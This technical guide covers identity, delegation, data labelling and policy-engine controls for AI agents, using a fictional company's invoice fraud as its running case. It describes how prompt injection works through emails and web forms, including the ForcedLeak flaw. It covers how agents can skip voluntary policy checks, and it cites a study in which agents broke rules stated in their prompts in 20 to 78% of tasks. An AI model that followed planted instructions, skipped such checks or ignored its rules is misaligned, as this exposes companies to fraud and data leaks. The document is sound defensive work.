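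RFC 8693 doesn't enforce any of this. It can record a chain by placing one `act` field inside another, but the receiving system must base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier actors are included only for information. If an untrusted agent handled a request two steps earlier, the finance system therefore can't use the nested fields to refuse it. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal for a standard, that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across token types. A company that connects agents from several suppliers should test a whole chain, since each supplier may record it differently.

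The Coalition's guide lets agents that work together share one service account with a group label, although elsewhere it tells companies to eliminate shared accounts. The stricter advice is better for agents that change payments or supplier records, because a group label doesn't show which agent made the change.

### The confused deputy

A program with broad access rights becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks those rights gets it to use them on their behalf. Suppose a Northmere sales employee who may not read supplier contracts asks the invoice agent what the company pays for steel. If the agent logs in to the contract archive under its own identity, the archive checks the agent's permissions instead of the employee's and returns the contract, so the employee learns the price without breaking into any system.

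A delegated token solves this problem by letting the archive check the employee's rights as well as the agent's. The employee has no rights to the archive, so it denies the request. The Coalition's guide calls for this check at every hand-over and at the final system. Checking only when the employee first connects to the agent would confirm that the employee may use it, but the archive would still rely on the agent's rights.

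The forged email is harder to guard against because the impostor had no account at Northmere, and so no rights for the supplier system to check. The agent used its own right to edit bank details, and the supplier system couldn't distinguish the impostor's request from a genuine one. Anyone can write to the invoice mailbox, so Northmere should assume that a stranger might get to use any right the agent can use on an emailed request. By that standard, the agent can be allowed to read the order an invoice cites, as long as it never sends the result back to the sender, but it shouldn't be able to edit a bank account in response to an email.

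Delegation can also increase the risk. If the procurement manager asks the agent to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction, the agent may carry out that instruction with the manager's rights. The manager's and agent's names would both appear correctly in the log, but only the limits on the agent and the task would prevent the action. A user with broad permissions is therefore a reason to tighten those limits.

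### Segregation of duties across two systems

In the Northmere theft, the agent chose the account that would receive the money and proposed the payment. Segregation of duties still looked intact because the treasurer released the payment, and a test of only whether the agent could approve payments would have found nothing wrong.

If $R_s(p)$ is what party $p$ can do in system $s$, a review has to examine everything the party can do across all the systems:

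$$R(p) = \bigcup_s R_s(p)$$

A conflict exists if $R(p)$ contains both actions in a forbidden pair, such as changing where a supplier's money goes and proposing a payment to that supplier. Northmere could test for this in five steps:

1. List the forbidden pairs as business actions, because each system has its own names for permissions.
2. List every permission that makes each action possible, including indirect ones such as the right to edit a supplier's telephone number.
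3. Collect everything each agent can reach. This includes its own rights, those any user can delegate to it, those of other agents it can call and any keys it can read.
4. Flag every agent that can perform both actions in a pair.
5. Try the combination in a test copy of the systems. A tester logs in as the agent, changes a dummy supplier's bank account and proposes a payment to that supplier. At least one system should refuse.

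The third step needs care when the agent uses delegated tokens. The agent might change a supplier's bank account for a procurement officer and, five minutes later, propose a payment to that supplier for a clerk. Each token correctly limits the agent's rights to one user and one task, but the same software has done both jobs. Northmere can prevent this by limiting what any user may delegate to the agent, or by having code refuse a payment proposal from an actor that recently changed the supplier's account.

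Using two agents doesn't always restore the separation. The Coalition's guide warns that agents can pass requests to one another and together do what neither could do alone. Even agents that don't communicate may share a weakness. If a supplier agent and a payment agent both read the forged email, both may treat it as genuine. Procurement's phone call to the supplier avoids this because it doesn't rely on the email.

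The example in the Coalition's guide is an invoice agent that can read invoices and purchase orders, propose payments, and make small payments automatically. One sample rule allows a payment of up to 5,000 if the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. This rule could allow a €4,000 payment to a genuine supplier's altered account, unless the change raised the risk score to 70 or more. The agent also has no permission to edit supplier records, which is a more dependable protection than the payment rule.

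Northmere can also search its existing logs and flag any payment proposal made by the same actor that last changed the supplier's bank account. This search would have caught the €18,400 payment if it had run before the treasurer's afternoon release. It works only if both systems use the same identifier for the agent, which is a good reason to stop using shared accounts.

### What NIST has settled and what it still asks

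NIST published a draft paper and two blog posts on agent identity in 2026, none of which is a formal standard. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. The proposal leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now. NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

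The August post, which draws on those comments, takes firmer positions and says that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates it. Companies should avoid shared credentials, long-lived keys and broad access, and should build on existing standards such as OAuth. NIST believes today's technology can support short-lived tokens with narrow rights, and cautions against using constant requests for human approval as a substitute.

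The post promised a follow-up on principles for durable design, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which appeared on 27 October. Neither post gives a company a tested design to copy. NIST plans to supply one in a practice guide, with examples built from commercial products, but Galluzzo still described the project as planned in a conference session on 10 November.

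The February paper shows how much that project has to work out. Some of its questions matter directly to Northmere:

- What information must an agent's identity carry, and should it stay fixed or change with each task?
- How can a company set least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- What should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, and the user may not be allowed to see the combined result?
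- How can a company link an agent's identity to the person who approves its action?

The Coalition's guide addresses the first by giving the agent one lasting identity and each running copy its own identity, with the model and code versions attached. Northmere can then follow the agent over several years and still find out which version handled a particular invoice.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that plans its own steps, because the access it will need is hard to list in advance. A company can start such an agent with read access and make it request anything further for one task at a time, but a person or another system must then judge each request. Northmere has largely avoided this problem for routine invoices by writing the risky steps as fixed code, so it can list the access they require in advance.

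### Keeping an inventory of agents

A company can't limit or withdraw the rights of an agent it doesn't know about. The Coalition's guide recommends a central registry of agents that holds each one's identifier, version, permitted runtime identities, owner, risk level and current state. Testing for conflicting duties requires more, including the agent's permissions and its links to other agents. An entry at Northmere might contain:

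| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | `invoice-agent`, with the current model and code versions |
| Purpose | Reads supplier invoices and investigates disputes for clerks |
| Agent owner | Accounts payable manager |
| Own permissions | Read the invoice mailbox and contract archive |
| Delegated permissions | Read invoices and orders in the finance system for accounts payable clerks |
| Other agents it can call | Translation agent, for one document at a time |
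| Risk level | High, because its output leads to payments |
| State and review date | Active; next review 1 March 2027 |
| Credentials | Tokens from the authorization server; no keys stored in other systems |

The owner is responsible for much more than keeping the entry current, so if that person leaves, Northmere should appoint a successor or suspend the agent. In a similar example from Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity*, a company registers a procurement agent with the procurement director as its owner before the agent starts work.

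To find agents that employees set up without telling anyone, Northmere can compare the registry with other records, such as the authorization server's list of connected applications, the accounts and keys in each business system, and payments to companies that supply language models. Any account or key without a matching entry needs an explanation. Northmere should repeat the comparison regularly, since an employee can connect a new agent the day after a review.

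An agent that runs on an employee's computer under that employee's login is the hardest to find, because it creates no new account. NIST warns that such local agents make a central registry difficult to maintain. The company can look for unusual activity, such as a clerk's account that opens 400 records in ten minutes or is active all night. A slow agent's activity may still look like a person's, so the company also needs an easy way for staff to register the agents they use.

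To withdraw an agent's access, Northmere should first stop the authorization server from issuing it new tokens. It then has to cancel the tokens already in use, delete any keys or local accounts in the business systems, and withdraw any authority the agent passed to others. A system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. If 1,000 invoices arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, a token with an hour left could let the agent handle another 100, but only one or two if it expires within a minute.

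Northmere should mark the entry as retired instead of deleting it, because old logs will still contain the agent's identifier. Someone should then try the old credentials on every system the agent used. A key that still works may belong to an account that the inventory missed.

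## Controlling the data the agent reads and passes on

Permissions determine which systems an agent can open, but they don't control what it does with the contents. Northmere's invoice agent can read the invoice mailbox, which anyone can email, and the contract archive, which holds confidential prices. Once text from both is in the model's context, the model may copy a price into a reply to a supplier or accept a stranger's claim about a bank account as fact. Access checks wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read both sources.

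### Files shared too widely

Suppose someone in Northmere's personnel department saved a spreadsheet of warehouse salaries in a folder that all staff can open. Few people outside the department knew it was there. When a clerk asks what the warehouse team costs, an agent that searches company files by meaning can find the spreadsheet in seconds. The clerk always had permission to open it, and the agent only made it easier to find. Security teams call this overly broad access "oversharing".

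A search tool can cause a similar leak even when the folder permissions are right. Many such tools search an index, a separate copy of the files' contents that may not keep the original permissions. Sure (2026) calls such a leak unauthorized retrieval in *AGL-1*, a conceptual model for governing company AI, and recommends checking the user's rights and purpose at every search. Checking rights alone wouldn't protect the salary file, because the clerk would pass that check.

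Northmere needs data classification to protect overshared files. This means marking each file with its level of sensitivity, so that code can keep anything marked "personnel, confidential" out of the agent's search results, even if the folder's permissions would let the agent read it. Northmere should also find the sensitive files that all staff can open, and restrict them before it connects the agent.

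If the search log shows that a clerk in accounts payable received a confidential personnel file, the control has failed. Sure suggests recording the query, the identity behind it, the documents and versions, and the reason for allowing access, though the log needs its own privacy limits. Northmere can also test the control by putting a dummy salary file in an open folder and asking the agent about it from a clerk's account.

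### Permitted items that become sensitive together

A sales employee can't get the price Northmere pays for steel from the contract archive, but may be able to work it out from other records that sales staff can read. Delivery notes show that 400 tonnes arrived last month, and a budget report shows that Northmere spent €312,000 with the steel supplier. Dividing the spending by the tonnage gives €780 a tonne.

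A person could do the same sum, but an agent can do it for every supplier in one request. Checking access to each document separately doesn't help, because the employee is allowed to read both. Northmere has to restrict the combination, for example with a rule that a supplier's quantities and spending are confidential when they appear together. It won't foresee every combination, so it should also limit each task to the records that task needs, as it already does for disputed invoices.

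In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose rules that tie access to an agent's memory to the data's classification, purpose and retention period. Like delegated permissions, these limits can tighten but not loosen when one agent calls another. In their own evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that broke its policies, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks.

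A failure to control what the agent passes on is hard to see in an access log, because every read looks proper. Reviewers should sample the agent's answers for figures that don't appear in any single record the user can open, such as the price per tonne. They should also check tasks that read records from an unusual number of suppliers.

### Records that disagree

A supplier's contract gives Northmere 60 days to pay, the finance system lists 30, and the supplier's latest email asks for 14. A model with all three figures in its context may use any of them without mentioning the conflict.

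Northmere should decide in advance which system is authoritative for each field, such as the contract archive for payment terms and the supplier system for bank accounts. Code can then compare the values and hold the invoice if they differ. Always accepting the newest value would be dangerous, since a forged email is often the newest document in the case. A search may also return a contract that a later one has replaced, so the archive has to mark which version is in force.

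Sure's CAGE-1 recommends testing agents on stale data and conflicting policies, and expects an agent to hold, narrow or escalate an action when its sources conflict. Northmere can run such a test by changing a payment term in a copy of the finance system and checking whether the next invoice stops. In daily work, a payment whose timing doesn't match the contract suggests that the comparison has failed. A sudden fall in reported conflicts may also mean that the code has stopped comparing.

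### Model output that becomes an official record

Suppose a contract lets a supplier raise prices by 3% above inflation. The model summarizes this as "increases capped at 3%", and the agent saves the summary in the supplier record. The next month, the agent reads the summary and disputes a correct invoice. A clerk who checks the dispute against the supplier record will see the same 3% cap, because the agent put it there.

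Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, makes such an error traceable. For every value that a model supplies, Northmere should store the source document, the model version, the date, and the person or check that confirmed it. Unconfirmed values belong in a separate "proposed" field, which later steps can't use as fact. In *AGL-1*, Sure similarly says that entries in an agent's long-term memory should have a source, a version and an expiry date, and that people should be able to correct them.

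Northmere can find contaminated records by tracing a sample of official values back to their origin. If a value traces back to the agent's own earlier output, and no document or person supports it, unverified text has entered the official records.

### A supplier's email as evidence and as instruction

Prompt injection is a similar data problem. The agent has to read an invoice email because the email is its only source for what the supplier claims. But the email may also contain an instruction to the agent, such as to forward a contract. A language model receives Northmere's instructions and the supplier's words as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates them.

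Newer models resist such instructions much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 949 simulated test cases per model. Without any added defence, 36.1% of the attacks worked on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. They caution that, in a large-scale test, attackers who adapt their wording have had some success against every frontier model. Such resistance wouldn't have prevented the theft at Northmere, which needed no hidden instruction.

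In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce. An outsider could enter text in a public sales enquiry form that caused an agent to send customer records, including sales contacts' details, outside the company. Noma demonstrated the leak but did not report a theft. Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses. An agent might still treat a form entry as an instruction, but it could no longer send data to addresses that were not on the list.

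### How labels travel with the data

Salesforce's change restricts where any data can go. Information-flow control is more selective, because it bases each decision on where the particular data came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for AI agents called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. The method has four steps:

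1. When a tool returns data, code attaches two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
2. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind.
3. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with the rules for that tool.
4. If the labels break a rule, code refuses the call or passes it to a person. If the call goes ahead, its result gets labels too.

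Let $u$ be 1 for untrusted data and 0 for trusted data, and let $R$ be the set of permitted readers. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$u_z = \max(u_x, u_y), \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

If legal, procurement and accounts payable may read the contract, and procurement, accounts payable and the buyers may read the purchase order, only procurement and accounts payable may read a summary of both. The agent may make a sensitive change only if $u = 0$ for both the decision to make it and the values that matter. It may send $z$ to recipients $Q$ only if every recipient is a permitted reader ($Q \subseteq R_z$).

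These rules don't solve the steel-price problem. Sales staff are allowed to read both the delivery notes and the budget report, so they remain in the intersection, and Northmere still needs its separate rule for that combination.

Labels also have to stay attached to whatever the agent saves. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system, partly from Microsoft, for agents that run commands on a computer. It stores the labels with each file, so a later session that opens the file inherits the restrictions. An older finance system may have nowhere to store such a label, in which case Northmere would have to keep it in a separate table.

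### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the planner away from untrusted text

A language model mixes everything in its context, so it is safest to treat its whole output as untrusted if any input is untrusted. Under that rule, an ordinary agent that has read one supplier's email could not make any sensitive changes for the rest of the task. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, and FIDES both avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

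*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a complete program for the task in advance. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents. Ordinary software runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and checks the rules before every tool call. Malicious text in an email can corrupt an extracted value, but it can't add a step to the program.

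FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner receives only a name for it, such as "email_1.body". It can pass the hidden text to another tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the text, but that makes the planner's own context untrusted. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. This leaves an attacker very little room to influence the planner, and a company may decide to accept the remaining risk.

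CaMeL's program can contain branches, and outside data may determine which one runs. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program, including the order of its steps, before it starts.

### One invoice with a new bank account

Northmere's fixed code already sets the steps for routine invoices before anyone opens the email, so it does the job of CaMeL's privileged model. Labels would add control over the values that pass through those steps. For the forged €18,400 email, they might begin like this:

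| Data | Source | Trust label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number, total and new bank account | Email | Untrusted | Accounts payable, procurement |
| Purchase order | Finance system | Trusted | Accounts payable, procurement, buyers |
| Contract price | Contract archive | Trusted | Accounts payable, procurement, legal |
| Bank account on file | Supplier system | Trusted | Accounts payable, procurement |

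The quarantined model extracts the order number, the total and the new account number. All three values remain untrusted, even if the model has copied them perfectly. Code then uses the order number to look up the purchase order.

Under the strict rule, the purchase order also becomes untrusted, because an untrusted number selected it. Northmere could not pay any invoice that arrived by email. It therefore needs an endorsement, a decision to treat particular data as trusted after a check. Its code could endorse the lookup if the order is open, belongs to the supplier, matches the total, and has a recorded delivery and no earlier invoice. The forged email might pass because the impostor had a genuine order number, but Northmere would then pay the real supplier for goods it had received.

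The new account number does not receive this endorsement. The rule for changing a supplier's bank account requires a trusted value, so code blocks the change and sends procurement a request that still carries the "untrusted" label. If procurement confirms the change through its usual phone call, an employee there enters the account, and the record shows who confirmed it and when.

If the agent drafts a reply to the impostor that mentions the contract price, code checks the price's reader labels and blocks the reply because the impostor isn't a permitted reader.

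*CaMeLoT* includes almost exactly the payment rule Northmere needs, which forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from tainted data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) goes further and requires the user either to state the recipient and the amount in the request or to confirm them. That suits an employee who asks an agent to pay a named person, but not a mailbox that receives 1,000 invoices a day, where those values have to come from the supplier record and the purchase order.

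### How much work agents still complete

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, into which researchers can plant malicious instructions. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

| Defence | Tasks | Models | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
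| FIDES | Office work | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | Travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES | Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Slack | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL | All four | 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The FIDES figures come from Costa and colleagues. In their separate attack test, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to block such tasks, and Northmere would want an emailed change of account to be blocked too.

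The table's results for CaMeL come from Xu and colleagues. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 16.7% to 0.14%, but small models often couldn't write the programs it needs. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

CaMeL reduces success less for stronger models. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without its rules on data, so these figures measure only the effect of planning without seeing the documents. The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

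Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons are unfair to the defences, because in practice a company would make an unprotected agent ask a person before each consequential action. With that requirement, the unprotected agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Their system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels so that it could avoid breaking the rules.

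Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. This would be risky at Northmere, because a clerk who vouched for a whole invoice email would also make its bank account number trusted. People should vouch for single fields instead.

On 17 office-type tasks, *Flowsh* also needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task as a permissive sandbox (a sandbox restricts which files and networks a program can use). Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

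### Where labels fail

The rules depend on someone labelling the data accurately. If suppliers can edit their own telephone numbers through a web portal, Northmere shouldn't mark everything in the supplier system as trusted, because an impostor with a stolen portal password could enter the number that procurement will call. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so its labels will probably be less accurate.

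Data can also lose its label when a person or an agent copies it. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent pasted text from a database into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. The attack worked even though CaMeL protected each agent separately. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in the researchers' benchmark. Northmere would need the same separation for its translation agent and for any email text that a clerk pastes into an internal ticket.

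Labels that spread too far cause the opposite problem. One supplier's comment in a monthly report makes the whole report untrusted, then the forecast that uses it, then any order that relies on the forecast. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and notes that strict limits can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Labelling each field separately slows the spread. Endorsements reverse it, but a bad check at any endorsement can let false data through. If Northmere's staff have to release dozens of ordinary invoices a day, the labels are too broad, and staff will soon stop reading what they release.

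A correct label records where data came from, but the data may still be false. An employee can mistype an account number, and a thief can take over a real supplier's email account. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks through trusted sources, and the model's own mistakes, from their system's scope. False content can also lead an agent down a harmful branch of its own approved plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with fake buttons. At Northmere, an email that falsely describes a genuine invoice as a duplicate could similarly lead the agent to hold the invoice, leaving the supplier unpaid. Each branch therefore has to be safe even when the agent takes it for the wrong reason. For example, every held invoice could have a date on which a clerk must look at it.

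## Checking each action before it runs

Permissions and data labels protect Northmere only if software applies them when the agent acts. A policy engine, which is a component outside the agent, does this by allowing, blocking or escalating each proposed action. Because it receives requests to every business system, it can also apply rules that no single system could enforce.

### How a policy engine works

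Suppose Northmere's payment code proposes to pay a supplier €18,400. The engine handles the proposal in five steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call before the finance system receives it.
2. It reads the arguments, such as the supplier, amount and order number, and looks up other facts it needs, such as who last changed the supplier's bank account.
3. It evaluates every rule that applies to payment proposals.
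4. It allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person.
5. It records the call, the facts, the version of the rules and the decision.

The facts in the second step have to come from a source the agent can't influence. If the agent could itself report that procurement had confirmed a new account, a forged email might lead it to do so.

The agent also must not be able to bypass the engine. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine to run. Northmere can enforce compliance by giving the finance system's credentials to the engine instead of the agent. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, go further by using hardware to isolate agents from the software that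 enforces the rules, so that a compromised agent can't alter those rules.

A rule can also fail because a tool does more than its name suggests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions may leave out side effects. If Northmere's "close ticket" tool also emails the supplier, a rule about outgoing emails won't stop that email. *AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this problem in programming agents by checking the system calls and network requests a tool makes while it runs. It would be easier for Northmere to offer only narrow tools. A "propose payment" tool with separate fields for supplier and amount is much easier to check than one that runs any database command.

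Northmere should hold all changes while the engine is down. This may delay payments, which is a nuisance, but letting them through unchecked could allow fraud. The engine should also recheck each payment when the treasurer releases it, because someone may have changed the supplier's account since the morning.

### One rule in Cedar and Open Policy Agent

One useful rule for Northmere is that its payment code may propose a payment of up to 2% more than the purchase order, unless the invoice software itself made the last change to the supplier's bank account. In Cedar, a language for access rules, it could look like this:

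```cedar
permit (
  principal == Service::"invoice-payments",
  action == Action::"ProposePayment",
  resource
)
when { context.invoiceCents * 100 <= context.orderCents * 102 }
unless { resource.accountChangedBy in Group::"invoice-software" };
```

The `principal` is the identity making the request, the `resource` is the supplier, and `context` holds the details of this payment. The group "invoice-software" contains both the agent and the payment code. Without the group, the agent could change the account under one identity and the payment code could propose the payment under another.

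The forged €18,400 invoice meets the `when` condition because its amount equals the order's. But the agent changed the account, so the `unless` condition applies and the rule doesn't permit the payment. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so it refuses this payment.

If a colleague later adds a broader `permit` for urgent payments, this rule won't stop Cedar from allowing an urgent payment to the altered account. A separate `forbid` rule would, because in Cedar a `forbid` overrides every `permit`. But Cedar skips a rule it can't evaluate, so the `forbid` would have no effect if the supplier system didn't report who changed the account. Northmere should therefore use both rules and reject requests with missing facts.

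Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so escalation needs extra software. *OpenKedge* (2026) handles this by marking certain rules as requiring a person. Another policy engine, Open Policy Agent, can check the same conditions in its own language, Rego, and return "escalate" directly. Escalation would suit this rule, because the supplier may really have changed banks.

Cedar also evaluates each request on its own, which makes it hard to write rules that depend on earlier steps, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out. Northmere's rule works only because the supplier system stores who changed the account. A rule against emailing outsiders after reading a contract would need a record of what the agent has read.

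Newer engines keep such a record. *Sapien* (2026) checks each proposed call against the path so far and updates its record when the call returns. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a confidential one. Dogwood, a policy language that can refer to earlier events, can express this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but can only approximate it if the agent types commands into a general-purpose shell.

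### Policies that take the path into account

Kaptein and colleagues make the execution path central to their theory of agent governance. They argue that many violations are properties of a sequence of actions, and that no single action reveals them. Reading a customer database may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an email sent after reading the database could leak its contents. They define a policy $j$ as a function of four inputs:

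$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent and its registered details, such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the path so far, including the input and output of each step. $s^*$ is the proposed action, and $\Sigma$ is a shared state that holds facts about all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor can recompute a decision later.

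An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense. Telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to propose such an email, but doesn't block the email if the agent proposes it anyway.

Enforcing rules in code, rather than only stating them in an agent's prompt, can make a large difference. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, put all the rules in the agents' prompts and counted violations of those that code could have enforced. Agents broke at least one such rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. The highest figure came from tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Enforcing the same rules in code made these violations impossible. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5 broke rules in 20% of airline tasks, compared with 52%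 for GPT-4o.

Ordinary access control does enforce its limits, but it usually considers only the agent and the type of action. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, it is a policy that returns 0 if the agent may take actions of that type and 1 if it may not, regardless of the path $P_i$. An agent that is allowed to read the database and send emails can therefore do one after the other.

The two approaches overlap more than the theory suggests. Northmere stores who last changed a bank account, so Cedar can use that part of the path as an ordinary fact. Kaptein and colleagues similarly recommend that practical systems keep a few values per task, such as the highest data sensitivity so far and whether a person has approved the action, instead of rereading the whole path.

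The paper's main example of a rule that needs shared state is an information barrier at a financial institution. One agent works for the advisory side, which knows about pending deals, and another works for the trading side, which must not know about them. The advisory agent reads a deal file and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent has permission for its own actions, but together those actions may carry information across the barrier. The engine records in the shared state $\Sigma$ that the advisory agent has read restricted data. When that agent proposes the delegation, the policy returns 1 and the engine can block the delegation.

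Kaptein and colleagues say that one agent's path is not enough to evaluate this policy. It might be enough in this simple case, because the advisory agent's own path contains both the deal file and the proposed delegation. But if a third agent read the file and passed on an unlabelled summary, the advisory agent's path would not show where the summary came from, so evaluating the policy would need shared state.

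### Testing the combined score

An engine usually applies several policies to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into a single score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose Northmere's agent wants to send an email outside the company. The most sensitive data it has read in this task is level 3 on a scale of 5, so a policy on data leaks returns 3/5, or 0.6. Another policy limits tasks to 40 steps and returns a score that rises with each step. At step 12 it returns 12/40, or 0.3. The combined score is

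$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.7) = 0.72$$

If Northmere escalates anything above 0.7, a person has to approve this email.

The formula treats 0.6 and 0.3 as probabilities, but they are only positions on two scales. Nobody has found that 60% of emails sent after reading level 3 data break a rule. The arithmetic also produces odd results. At step 4, an email with the same contents and recipient would score 0.64 and go out without approval.

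Multiplying the terms also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Even if 0.6 and 0.3 were true probabilities, the chance of at least one violation could range from 0.6, if the less likely violation occurred only with the other, to 0.9, if the two never occurred together. Policies that cover similar problems will often overlap. Twenty policies that each return only 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so a company could stop harmless actions just by adding policies. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running new policies without enforcement first.

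Their measure of risk across a company can also miss the riskiest action in a task. They propose to maximize the value of completed tasks while keeping the sum of each task's expected final score below a limit. But the policy on data leaks returns zero for any action that sends nothing outside. If the agent sends the email, its riskiest action, at step 12 and closes a ticket at step 13, the final score is 13/40, or about 0.33, and the total leaves out the email.

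Yes-or-no policies avoid all of these problems. If every policy returns 0 or 1, the combined score is 1 whenever the action breaks at least one of them, and the formula needs no assumption about independence. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to take this form. Northmere could replace the leak score with a rule that refers any external email to a person for review once the agent has read data at level 3 or above, and make the step limit a separate rule.

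The paper reports no experiment. All three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine, and they say the engine's scores currently indicate severity and aren't calibrated probabilities. They describe agents calling the engine before each step, so a buyer should test whether an agent can skip that call.

### What fixed rules cost in completed work

Hong and colleagues found no sign that strict rules stop an agent from doing its job. When code enforced the rules, GPT-5's success rate as an in-car assistant rose from 59% to 72%. Success rates were also higher in the other tests, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. They attribute the improvement to the error messages, which gave a blocked agent the reason so that it could try a permitted alternative.

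Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, found a larger drop in task completion. They work at the software company Redpanda, which has its own version of the system they tested. The tested system uses Cedar to check the agent's calls to simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two ticketing systems, and removes protected data from the replies. When the data rules were only in the prompt, the agent received protected data, included it in its answer or made a forbidden change in 57.6% of runs. Adding the system reduced this to 0.2%. But the share of runs in which a model judged that the agent had done what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%.

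Much of that fall comes from the choice of tasks. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through the system unchanged, and the judge found that agents fulfilled the request in 90% of runs on those five. In 12 others, the system was supposed to refuse or hold the request. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary work a company would lose.

The systems also differ in how much information they return to a blocked agent. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a generic failure, without rule names or internal reasons. Northmere could tell the agent that an invoice exceeds its order by more than 2%, because this helps the agent find the right order. Northmere should keep the reason out of any reply to the supplier, because someone impersonating the supplier could use it to adjust the next invoice.

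### VeriWeave Govern and the cost of caution

VeriWeave Govern is a research system that adds checks on evidence to fixed rules. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, give it three possible decisions with a fixed order of priority:

- **Deny** if any matching rule prohibits the action.
- **Review** if no rule prohibits it but a rule calls for a person, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches.
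- **Allow** in all other cases.

Each rule lists the types of evidence it requires. A change of bank account at Northmere might require a record of procurement's phone call, and no number of emails from the supplier could replace that record. VeriWeave uses a statistical score to decide whether to accept each document. The final decision follows fixed rules but can still be wrong if a score is wrong.

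The main test used 60,000 invented cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services. VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Ordinary role-based access control was right in only 58.6% and wrongly allowed many actions. This comparison is a poor guide to performance in real companies, because a program generated both the cases and the correct answers using ideas about evidence and review that VeriWeave applies and role-based control lacks.

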